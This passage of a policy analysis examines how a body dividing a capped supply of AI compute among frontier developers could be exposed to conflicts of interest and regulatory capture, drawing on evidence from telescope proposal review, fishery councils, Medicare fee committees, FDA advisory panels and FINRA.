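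In 2018 the institute removed applicants' names from proposals. Reviewers' names were already secret, so both sides were now anonymous. In the first round under this system, 8.7 per cent of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0 per cent of those led by men, according to *Focus on the Science, Not the Scientist*. There were only about 40 winners, and one fewer success for a woman would have made the rates equal, so that round alone doesn't prove much. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, examined the change over a longer period. Their data covered 15,545 applicants over 16 rounds, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the same title, including earlier rounds in which the institute had made names less prominent. Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, reported that NASA and other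 agencies had since adopted the method.

STScI suspects that the gap between men and women was only "the tip of the iceberg" and lists institutional reputation and seniority among other possible biases. Reputation could also bias a compute regulator, whose evaluators might trust a company known for talking about safety more than its tests justify. Anonymity would be hard to arrange, though, because an expert could probably tell which of five companies was planning a run from the run's size, the chips or the behaviour of the company's earlier models.

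### Why the comparison with science is weak

Reviewers of scientific proposals rarely stand to lose billions if a rival wins. INCITE usually awards no more than two million node-hours per machine, which on Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge, equals about 900 accelerator chips running for a year. A change of 0.01 in A's risk multiplier would be worth more than that, and A could spend far more than a physicist on lawyers, studies and former officials.

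Science also has many qualified people with no stake in a given proposal. STScI's *Conflicts of Interest* bars panelists from reviewing a proposal if they are involved in a closely competing one, meaning that an impartial panel that approved one would be unlikely to approve the other. They can't read or grade the proposal, and they leave the room while others discuss it. The institute expects these conflicts to concern specific proposals, so that nobody has to sit out a whole category. But when total compute is fixed, every developer competes with every other for the same chips. A panelist from one developer would have a reason to mark down all the others, and a panel that excluded all the developers' employees would lose many of the people who know the systems best.

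Speed is another difference. INCITE reviews proposals over four months and makes awards once a year. A frontier developer that waited that long could lose its lead.

Scientific merit may even be the wrong thing to reward. INCITE (2026) asks its reviewers how likely a project is to make "high-impact advances in its field". For capabilities research, that test would favour the fastest developers, as benchmarking would. Merit review is better suited to a reserve for safety or public-interest research, where the regulator wants faster progress.

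### How much to leave to judgement

A formula based on past use gives the same quota to a reckless developer as to a careful one with the same history. To treat them differently, someone has to decide which runs are high-stakes, which tests count, how to turn the results into a number and when to test again. A company can try to influence each of these decisions, and so can a government that wants to help or hurt it.

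The regulator could use a few broad grades instead of a continuous scale. With multipliers of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, evaluators wouldn't have to defend a difference of one hundredth. But a borderline decision between the top two grades would change A's quota by 30,000 H100-equivalents, so the companies would fight harder over fewer decisions.

The allocating body could also reward developers for actions that are easy to verify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a safety regime. It is much easier to check whether a company has let inspectors in than to estimate how likely its next model is to cause a catastrophe. But a company that admits inspectors and does the minimum they require would get the same access as one that does much more.

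A compromise would be to set quotas by formula and let evaluators adjust them within a narrow range. Even if the multiplier could vary only between 0.9 and 1.1, A would get about 24,000 more H100-equivalents with the best grade than with the worst, almost as much as D's entire quota.

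## What conflict of interest and capture mean here

Whoever sets a risk multiplier or a baseline year can favour one developer over the others. If they also work for a developer or own its shares, they have a conflict of interest. Medicine has a careful definition of the term, because doctors who take money from drug companies also test and prescribe their drugs. In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The US Institute of Medicine drew on his work in 2009. Its version, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence.

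The primary interest is the purpose a role exists to serve. For a member of the administering body, that is to divide the cap as the law intends. The secondary interest can be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a colleague. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary one. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than the others. The conflict is the situation that brings the primary and secondary interests together, and it exists whether or not anyone acts on it. If A's head of research sits on the body when it votes on how to rate A's chips, she has a conflict of interest even if she votes against A.

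It is hard to judge a member of the body by her motives or her decisions. The National Academies say that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that a thorough attempt would be intrusive. Few people can tell whether a technical decision was right, and they may learn that it was wrong only after it has done damage. Many decisions also have more than one defensible answer. For instance, Nvidia's H20 chip is far more useful for running finished models than for training them, so a member could defend a wide range of ratings for it.

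Two public duties can also conflict. An official who must both slow dangerous research and keep domestic developers ahead of foreign ones has a conflict of obligation, which recusal wouldn't solve.

### Related terms

People often use several other words as if they meant the same thing:

- Bias is a consistent lean in someone's judgement, whatever its cause. An engineer who has always worked with Nvidia chips might rate Google's too low without owning shares in either company.
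- Corruption is the abuse of an office for private gain. An official might delay D's application in return for a job at A.
- Rent-seeking is spending money to get a larger share of existing wealth. A might spend $50 million on lobbyists to win 10,000 extra permits, worth $110 million at the earlier auction price. This can be entirely legal.
- Cartel behaviour is an agreement between competitors to compete less. A and B might agree that neither will sell permits to D.
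- Capture is the repeated steering of regulation towards the industry and away from the public. A, B and C might get the body to reject newcomers year after year, although the law tells it to admit them.

A conflict of interest can lead to any of these, but capture can also happen without one. Officials who own no shares in the industry and don't hope to work in it can still come to rely on its data and arguments.

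### Stigler on why industries want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, challenging the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. The article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

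An industry can ask the state for subsidies, fixed prices, limits on new competitors or help against substitute products. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would seek control of entry, because cash attracts newcomers who share it, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit with existing companies. He used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. Free compute quotas based on past use would favor existing developers in the same way.

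Stigler's evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where more roads were well surfaced. For four-wheel trucks, these factors explained about half the variation between states. The first two suggest that farmers and railways influenced the rules. The third could have another explanation, because a state that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better.

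Stigler argued that small companies have more influence in politics than their market share would give them. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. He thought such influence was typical of industries with many companies, so his argument may apply less to a handful of AI developers. But it suggests that D could get more computing power from a political division than from a proportional one.

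The theory explains less well why regulation starts. ProMarket (2021) notes that industries have opposed too many new rules for all of them to have been the industry's idea.

### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars and journalists find capture too easily. Stigler had proposed inferring a law's purpose from its effects. But every regulation makes some companies richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. A compute cap, for example, would raise the value of existing quotas even if nobody had lobbied for it.

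Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that the industry consistently or repeatedly directs towards its own interests and away from the public's, by its own intent and action. Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- State what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
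- Show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict intent requirement may cause them to miss real cases of capture. They illustrate the opposite mistake, finding capture on too little evidence, with an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though scholars have often cited it as proof that capture occurred.

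Capture can also be weak or strong. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. An example would be A obtaining an extra 5,000 chips through a generous conversion rate while the cap still slowed research. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. This would happen if the developers kept persuading the body to raise the total while it refused quotas to newcomers, because the cap would then block competition without slowing research.

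The first part of the test would be easier to apply to a compute law if the purpose of the quotas were written into the statute. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can infer the public interest from laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. If a law's stated aims were both a delay and room for new companies, critics could judge the quotas against them.

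### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly made the charge of regulatory capture. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in October 2025 he accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was criticising a proposed industry regulator that would test models before release. He predicted queues, a Chinese victory and "pure regulatory capture", according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told the developers to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption, and said they wanted one so they could form a cartel.

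The critics make two separate arguments. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up can't, whereas legal liability would grow with the harm a company's product does. The other argument is that a slowdown preserves the current ranking of AI companies. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in September and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but questions whether the industry should police itself.

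The second argument applies more strongly to a compute cap. Audits cost little compared with the billions needed to build a frontier model, but grandfathered quotas would stop a rival from catching up no matter how much money it raised.

The New Indian Express reports that Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and it offers Stigler's theory as the answer. The developers don't accept that explanation. In the September essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported regulation despite accusations of hype and capture, and has tried to put "prudence over profit". A year earlier, he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people could already verify some of the company's warnings but would have to wait to verify others. The journalist Albergotti, who has covered the dispute,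 judged that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern.

Their more specific reply is that the rules they propose would exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The financial conditions matter most because many start-ups could afford a run of that size. The seven million H100-hours it takes would cost $14 million to $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour.

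In his November essay, Amodei also answers Townhall's complaint that he had said nothing about liability. He would keep existing civil liability and hold companies responsible for negligence even if they had followed the AI rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That weakens the argument about compliance costs more than the argument about rankings, because a start-up that outgrew the exemption would need a quota just as it became a serious competitor.

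### What would show which reading is right

By Carpenter and Moss's test, nobody has yet proved capture. The critics meet the first part, since they have an idea of the public interest, which is open competition and fast progress. The developers have a different one, in which a delay prevents disasters, and either could turn out to be wrong. Policy hasn't yet moved in the way the second part requires, because no binding cap exists. The third part is half met, since the developers have certainly lobbied in public, but the two sides dispute the developers' intent.

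The White House accord of 29 September is the closest thing to a result. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, promised to monitor their models and accept internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee. The newsletter AI Central argues that the developers among them already did all this, and that codifying the accord would burden only their rivals. But it also reports that the accord requires less than any signatory had publicly demanded, and the text has no enforcement mechanism. The accord's weakness is equally consistent with the companies writing rules to suit themselves and with the president opposing stronger ones.

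Some further evidence would help more than another essay:

- The division that developers support. A company seeking protection would want free quotas based on past use and no reserve for newcomers. One that mainly feared an accident could accept an auction, or a formula that reduced its own share.
- Costs that they accept alone. Besides delaying its next large training run, Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold, according to Freedom Bunker. That is some evidence of sincerity, though a company about to sell shares also benefits from a reputation for care.
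- Their private requests. Drafts sent to legislators, and internal estimates of how a rule would affect rivals, would be better evidence of intent than anything said in public.

Both a leading company and one that has fallen behind could call for pacing out of self-interest. The leader benefits from a rule that freezes everyone's position, while the company behind benefits from one that slows the leader. A change in the ranking would therefore reveal less about their motives than it might seem to.

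Both readings could also be correct, since a chief executive can fear his technology and want his company to win. The administering body doesn't need to know which motive is stronger, because a developer's employee who helped divide the cap would have a conflict of interest either way.

### Moving quotas without an openly partisan vote

A member who proposed giving A another 20,000 chips would have to explain why. It is easier to argue for a more accurate measurement or a more sensible definition. The table shows six choices of this kind.

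| Choice | One option and whom it favours | The alternative and whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline year | Early: developers that were already large | Recent: developers that have grown fast |
| Chip conversion rate | By arithmetic speed: owners of chips with relatively fast memory | By memory speed: owners of chips with relatively fast arithmetic |
| Boundary of capabilities research | Leave out work that also improves safety: developers that do a lot of it | Count it: developers that do little |
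| Entry threshold | High: start-ups, which need no quota | Low: large developers, whose small rivals need quotas too |
| Exemptions | For government work: developers with the contracts | None: developers without them |
| Timing of revisions | Rare: developers favoured by the old data | Frequent: developers growing faster than the rest |

The choice of baseline can make a large difference in a fast-growing industry. Suppose A, B, C and D now have 400,000, 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a year ago had 250,000, 150,000, 80,000 and 20,000. With today's fleets as the baseline, proportional division of a 300,000 cap gives them 120,000, 90,000, 60,000 and 30,000. With last year's fleets, it gives them 150,000, 90,000, 48,000 and 12,000. The earlier baseline gives A 30,000 more at the expense of C and D, and B has no reason to object because it gets the same amount either way.

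A conversion rate matters most if it changes after the division. Suppose C has 250,000 chips of its own design, each rated at 0.8 of an H100. With a quota of 60,000 H100-equivalents, C can run 75,000 of them for research. If the body later lowers the rating to 0.7, C can run about 85,700. But if the body had used 0.7 from the start, C's measured fleet and its quota would have been smaller, and C could have run only about 76,900. A member who wanted to help C would therefore wait until the quotas were final before asking the body to correct the rating to 0.7.

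The boundary of research would be harder to check because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. If 20,000 of A's 120,000 research chips do such work and the body stops counting those chips, A can use 20,000 more for other experiments. Larsen and Dean would count them. Anthropic's 14-day restriction on new models exempts safety research, and Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Such an exemption could be well justified and still favour the company that proposed it.

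Exemptions for government work raise a further difficulty. If the work is classified, an auditor without clearance couldn't check whether it was capabilities research.

A delayed revision can look like ordinary caution. Under Anthropic's framework, officials would review the entry criteria at least once a year. Suppose that a year after the division, A, B and C have doubled their fleets and D has quadrupled its own. A revision would raise D's quota from 30,000 to about 54,500 and cut A's from 120,000 to about 109,100. A could delay the revision by asking for one more study, and so keep the extra 10,900 or so for another year.

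The timing of a speed limit could also favor one developer. Amodei wants the responsible agency to be able to extend his proposed waiting period. If the agency always extended it just after A's model had cleared the wait, the extensions would hold back only A's rivals, even though the rule named no developer.

### Owners, employees and donors

Some people with an interest in these choices don't work for a developer. Vipra and Myers West argue in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that companies with large data centres have strong incentives to keep AI large in scale and to favour the businesses they partly own. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and held about 27 per cent of it when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing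 from Microsoft.

A Microsoft employee on the administering body would therefore represent a company that invests in two competing developers, supplies both, and trains its own models. It would be hard to predict which interest would prevail in a given vote. Nvidia has simpler interests. It would sell more chips if the total were larger, whoever received the quotas, and a favourable conversion rate would make its chips more attractive than Google's.

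An employee's shares can create a conflict of interest even when they are a tiny fraction of the company. The New Indian Express reported in September that Anthropic was preparing a listing expected to value it at over $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, one hundred-thousandth of the company would be worth $20 million, and a ruling that moved the share price by 1 per cent would change the value of that holding by $200,000. An expert on loan from a developer might keep such a holding while helping to set a conversion rate.

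Officials who own no shares in the companies they regulate may still hope to work for one. Carpenter and Moss cite an FCC commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured the industry and left in 2011 for a senior post at the cable company Comcast. They consider capture plausible in this case, but a later job doesn't prove that the votes were improper.

Critics have also traced donors' money to the people who might judge the developers. Amodei's essay names the nonprofit METR as an example outside evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but claims that Open Philanthropy provides some of METR's funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Townhall adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz,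 both early investors in Anthropic, fund much of the wider AI safety movement.

These opinion columns need checking. For example, Townhall states that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but the company's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead. The ties are also indirect. Someone at a nonprofit may own no shares and never speak to a donor, and a donor who fears AI may care more about slowing it down than about his investment. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, though, an evaluator that depends on an investor's donations has a conflict of interest when it grades a company he invested in, even if its staff are honest.

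Donors can also favor tighter limits. Carpenter and Moss note that activists and unions, as well as companies, can capture a regulator if they value some goal, such as safety, more than the public does. A nonprofit that wanted to stop AI development could use a seat on the body to press for smaller quotas than lawmakers intended. A disclosure form that covered only members' own shares would not reveal that interest, a spouse's job or a donor's investments.

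## Should the regulated developers have seats?

A law could keep developers' employees off the administering body, or give them seats and try to manage their conflicts of interest. Other fields use the second arrangement. In the United States, people who fish for a living help set their own catch limits, and doctors help set the relative fees for one another's work. How much harm comes from giving developers seats depends on what the members vote on, because the developers are rivals on some questions and allies on others.

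### Two votes among four developers

Suppose developers A, B, C and D have one seat each and must choose between equal losses and equal awards for dividing a cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents. Equal losses would give A 160,000, B 100,000, C 40,000 and D nothing. Equal awards would give A, B and C 80,000 each and D 60,000. A and B vote for equal losses and C and D vote for equal awards, so the vote is tied. Proportional division would also tie with either rule, getting the votes of C and D against equal losses and those of A and B against equal awards. If a tie leaves the existing rule in force, whoever wrote the first rule decides how the cap is divided.

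Votes weighted by fleet would give A and B 70 per cent of the total, so the equal-losses rule would win and D would get no quota. If the legislature instead added three public members with one vote each, the public members would decide, because either pair of developers would need two of them for a majority of four out of seven.

These votes are between named formulas. If members could propose any division, a new coalition could overturn any result. Suppose the proportional quotas give A 120,000, B 90,000, C 60,000 and D 30,000. B, C and D could vote to leave A with nothing and take 140,000, 105,000 and 55,000 respectively. A could then offer C 115,000 and D 60,000, keep 125,000 and leave B with nothing. B could respond with another offer, and so on without end.

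The four developers would vote together against a newcomer. Suppose the body considers a reserve of 30,000 for a start-up, E. Under proportional division, the reserve would take 12,000 from A, 9,000 from B, 6,000 from C and 3,000 from D. The developers would defeat it by four votes to three, even if all three public members supported E. With five public members, E could win, but only if all five supported it.

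The developers would also unite behind a looser cap. If the body could raise the total to 400,000, A and B could have what they would get under equal losses, and C and D could have what they would get under equal awards. That would end their dispute, but it would shorten the delay that the cap was meant to create.

### Arguments for seats

The argument from knowledge is that the body needs information only developers have, and that a seat is a good way to get it. The first claim is largely true. An engineer at A knows how much a training run slows down when it is spread over two data centres, and which chips do better in practice than their ratings suggest. The second claim is weaker, because the body can also demand machine logs, put questions in writing and hire people who have recently left a developer. A's representative would also have little reason to volunteer a fact that would reduce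 A's share of chips. Supporters of seats can answer that officials often don't know which log to ask for, and that an engineer in the room can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes.

Developers could also warn the body about rules that wouldn't work. A weekly quota, for example, would penalise a company that needs many chips one month and few the next. But developers don't need a vote to give such warnings, since the body could publish each draft rule and answer their objections.

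Another argument for giving developers seats is that companies obey a rule more readily, and sue over it less often, if they helped to write it. But D might not feel bound by a formula that A and B imposed on it, and E would have had no say at all. Consent also matters most where rules are hard to enforce, as in fishing, where inspectors can't follow every boat. A cap on computing power would be easier to enforce because inspectors can read the electricity meters of a few dozen data centres.

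Rivals also have good reason to watch each other. A's engineer would spot an unduly favourable conversion rate for C's chips sooner than a civil servant would, and B's engineer would notice if A labelled ordinary research as safety work. This scrutiny can't be relied on to protect E, because none of them gains by defending a newcomer.

 

Mutual suspicion doesn't require votes either. The body could remove the secrets from each developer's claims and send them to the others for comment.

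### Arguments against seats

The most obvious objection is that members will favour their employers, whether or not they mean to. Members can also trade favours, so it is not enough to reply that A has only one vote in seven and that B, C and D will resist any favour to it. For example, if A supports a generous rating for C's chips, and C supports an exemption for A's government contracts, B and D bear most of the loss.

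The developers' shared interest in excluding newcomers is harder to control because no rival would object. A legislature could write E's reserve into the law so that the body never votes on it. But somebody would still have to decide which applicants qualify, and developers with votes could set demanding conditions in the name of safety.

Giving developers seats could also expose trade secrets. To check a claim, the body may need to see a developer's chip orders, its research logs and the date of its next large run. If A's representative learned that D planned a run in March, A could bring its own forward or buy up permits that D needed. The body's staff could show members only totals, but then the members couldn't apply their expertise to individual claims, which is the main reason to give developers seats.

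### Fishing crews and companies that set their own limits

The US Regional Fishery Management Councils closely resemble a body on which developers would have seats. Congress created the eight councils in 1976 to manage fishing in federal waters, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026) describes how they work. The voting members are state fisheries officials, a regional director of the National Marine Fisheries Service, and people whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints from governors' lists for up to three years. Many appointees come from the fishing industry. Members decide by majority vote, and the Secretary reviews the councils' plans. Any division of fishing rights must be "fair and equitable", promote conservation and keep anyone from getting an excessive share.

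A 2003 Stanford University report found that more than 80 per cent of the citizens on the fishing councils represented the fishing industry, according to E Magazine's *Regional Councils*. The report also objected that the councils decided both how many fish people could catch and who could catch them. Members had a reason to set loose limits because a large catch is easier to divide than a small one, just as a cap of 400,000 would settle the developers' quarrel. Bangor Daily News' *Conflicts of interest mar U.S. fishing councils* cites a campaigner's figure that 60 per cent of members had a direct financial interest in the fisheries they managed. It also reports Stanford's conclusion that conflicts of interest were the main reason fish populations kept falling.

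That conclusion is too simple, because councils with similar structures have had different reputations. A law article, *Conflicts of Interest on Fishery Management Councils* (1996), used allegations about the North Pacific council, which covers Alaska, as its case study. By 2021, critics of another council were citing the North Pacific council as a model of leadership and transparency, according to Civil Beat's *In Alaska, conservation plays a key role* (2021). One Alaskan fisherman credited its leaders with listening to coastal towns and small-boat owners as well as large companies. Reputation is weak evidence of how well a council protects fish, but it suggests that leadership and openness matter along with membership.

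In 2006 Congress let the industry keep its seats on the fishery councils but countered the incentive to set loose limits by barring annual catch limits above the level a council's scientific advisers recommend. By federal figures, the share of assessed stocks subject to overfishing fell from about 17 per cent in 2007 to about 6 per cent in 2023. Plans to rebuild depleted stocks also helped, and the councils still appoint the scientists. Even so, the record supports giving the decision on the total to people other than those who divide it.

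The councils' rules on conflicts of interest are less reassuring. Members have had to disclose their fishing interests since 1986, and Congress banned some conflicted votes in 1996, according to a Federal Register notice. NMFS (2026) describes a process for vetting the disclosure forms. Under the current rule (Federal Register 2020), members generally can't vote on a decision if they have an interest of more than 10 per cent in the affected fishery's catch, its processing or marketing, or the vessels using the same gear, so a member with 9 per cent may vote for a higher catch limit that he will profit from. NMFS reasons that Congress was worried only about members who gain disproportionately compared with others in the same part of the fishery.

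Officials attribute a company's catch to an owner in proportion to his shares, but attribute all of it to an employee. If a company takes 40 per cent of the catch, an owner with a fifth of the shares is assigned 8 per cent and may vote, while a deckhand it employs is assigned the full 40 per cent and may not. The head of a trade association may usually vote as well, because NMFS treats the association's finances as separate from its members'. The New England council objected that lobbyists would almost never have to recuse themselves, and the North Pacific council pointed out that an association director's pay may depend on council decisions. NMFS kept its position but noted that a separate federal conflict-of-interest rule might restrict such a director.

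The 10 per cent rule would have odd results if applied to compute. A, B and C own 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the chips, so their employees couldn't vote on quotas. D owns exactly 10 per cent, so its employee could vote. The director of an association that all four developers paid for could also vote.

### Doctors who set one another's fees

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, offers better statistical evidence. It pays for each medical service by multiplying the service's relative value by a conversion factor, which was about $35.83 in 2014 before regional adjustments. Officials set the factor to keep total payments within a budget, so when one group of doctors wins a higher value for its work, the others get less, much as a larger quota for one developer leaves less for its rivals.

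A committee of the American Medical Association recommends the values, and Medicare accepts about 90 per cent of its recommendations. Specialties such as surgery and dermatology hold the seats, most of them permanently. When a service comes up for review, the specialties that perform it survey their members about the time and effort it takes and propose a value, which needs a two-thirds vote. Chan and Dickstein (2018), in *Industry Input in Policymaking*, analysed 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013 to see whether the committee favoured specialties whose interests resembled those of its members.

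Chan and Dickstein called two specialties closely affiliated if the two billed for a similar mix of services. Hand surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons share many procedures, so a change in fees tends to affect both in the same way, while pathologists share few with any other specialty. Some specialties may do harder work, so a simple comparison of fees would be misleading. Chan and Dickstein therefore compared proposals from the same meeting and adjusted for which specialties perform each service. Most of the remaining variation in affiliation came from which of the eligible specialties happened to join a proposal. After these adjustments, affiliation was unrelated to the price they would have predicted from the patients and the service.

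An increase of one standard deviation in affiliation raised a service's relative value by 10 per cent, an estimate also given in the published version, *Industry Input in Policy Making* (Chan and Dickstein, 2019). If all proposals had the same affiliation, about 1.9 per cent of revenue would move between specialties, or $1.3 billion of Medicare spending a year. The effect would vary widely by specialty, with emergency medicine gaining 17 per cent and infectious disease losing 5.8 per cent.

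Changing the number of seats would matter less. If each specialty had seats in proportion to its number of doctors, only about a fifth as much revenue would move between specialties. Internal medicine would have four seats instead of an average of 1.5, yet its revenue would rise by less than 1 per cent because it already benefits from the votes of surgeons, who bill for the same office visits. Similarly, if A, B and D all used Nvidia chips and C used its own, the other three would gain from a generous rating for Nvidia's chips, and a seat would do little to protect C.

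Chan and Dickstein also examined whether a biased committee might still be useful. In their model, the right price is θ and a specialty wants θ + b, where b is its bias. Everyone's loss is the square of the gap between the actual price and the one they want. When nobody can verify what the specialty says, it reveals more to a committee that shares some of its bias. The government may then do best with a committee whose bias lies between 0 and b. If b is large enough, though, the best committee has no bias. The best committee also becomes more neutral as verifiable evidence gets easier to produce.

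The data partly fit this model. Specialties with one standard deviation more affiliation surveyed about a third fewer doctors, which suggests that they put less effort into gathering evidence when the committee is friendly. But private insurers followed Medicare's price changes more closely when the committee had recommended them. When Medicare changed a price by 10 per cent on the committee's recommendation, private prices changed by about 9 per cent, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for Medicare's other price changes. Insurers followed slightly more closely when affiliation was high. Chan and Dickstein take this as a sign that the committee's prices contain more information, but insurers may follow a price for reasons other than its accuracy.

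For compute, both conditions in the model favour a neutral body. Each developer is strongly biased, since it would gladly take most of the cap, and a neutral body can verify much of the evidence from logs and power bills. The exception is whether research counts as safety or capabilities work, which can be as hard for an outsider to judge as the difficulty of an operation.

### Experts with ties to one company or several

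The body could appoint outside experts instead of employees, but many of them would have worked for a developer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had this problem with the expert committees that advise it on drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members with no ties. For members who served on advisory boards for that company alone, the ratio was 4.97. For those with ties to both the company and its competitors, it was 1.16, a difference that could be due to chance.

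If 60 per cent of members without ties voted for a drug, these ratios would correspond to about 69, 88 and 64 per cent. But companies may choose advisers who already like their products. A result that could be due to chance also doesn't prove that mixed ties are harmless.

Other studies are less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader one. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on members' votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported an earlier analysis of 221 meetings, which found that removing the conflicted members would not have changed any result. That finding is less reassuring for a compute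 body with four developers among its nine members, because 44 per cent of the votes would be conflicted.

Ties to several companies would also protect the public less in AI than in medicine. A drug committee usually votes on one company's product, and that company's competitors may want the product to fail. An expert who consulted for developers A, B, C and D might be neutral when one client would gain as much as another lost, but all four would want her to reject E's request.

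Public members' ties need checking too. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied how often these representatives were active in advocacy groups that took industry money. They point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these members' ties than to those of its scientists. The equivalent on a compute body might be a public member from a charity that an investor in A supports.

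Taking away companies' votes does not end their influence either. The 2026 review found that speakers from the public with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. PharmaVoice reports that speakers with a declared conflict gave 43 per cent of 1,481 testimonies over nine years. Many had received money for travel. Companies may have paid for people who already supported the drug to attend, but the committee still heard a skewed sample of opinion.

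### A public majority with industry members

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers, gives the industry seats on its board, but its by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. The 2007 plan for its first board provided for eleven public governors and ten industry governors. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms.

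Separate seats for small firms would help C and D, since A and B couldn't outvote them for every seat. The public majority could also overrule a united industry. But if ten industry governors agree, they need only one of the eleven public ones to win, ignoring any executives on the board. FINRA also has an easier task. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and mostly makes and enforces rules of conduct, so one firm's gain is rarely another's direct loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must also approve most of FINRA's rules.

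### Why recusal and disclosure are weak protection

Recusal works best when few members have a conflict in any one decision. With a fixed cap, every developer has an interest in every other developer's quota. If A's representative were recused only from votes on A's quota, she could still help A by voting to cut D's. Recusing all four representatives from every quota vote would prevent this, but would leave them no say in the body's main task. The fishery rule is looser still. According to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2024), recused members may state for the record how they would have voted, which shows colleagues who want a favour later how to vote.

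Regulators also tend to let conflicted members stay. In the 221 drug meetings, 28 per cent of members disclosed a conflict but only 1 per cent recused themselves. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*, a study of 34 meetings of the FDA's committee on gastrointestinal drugs, found that every conflicted member received a waiver and could vote. Conflicts on that committee still became less common, falling from 32 per cent of votes in 1996–2000 to about 10 per cent in 2016–2020. The committee's conflicts seem to have been reduced more by choosing members with fewer ties than by excluding conflicted ones.

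Disclosure can even make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested values to them. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know of this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know. Some advisers may have felt that the warning made it acceptable to exaggerate, or may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

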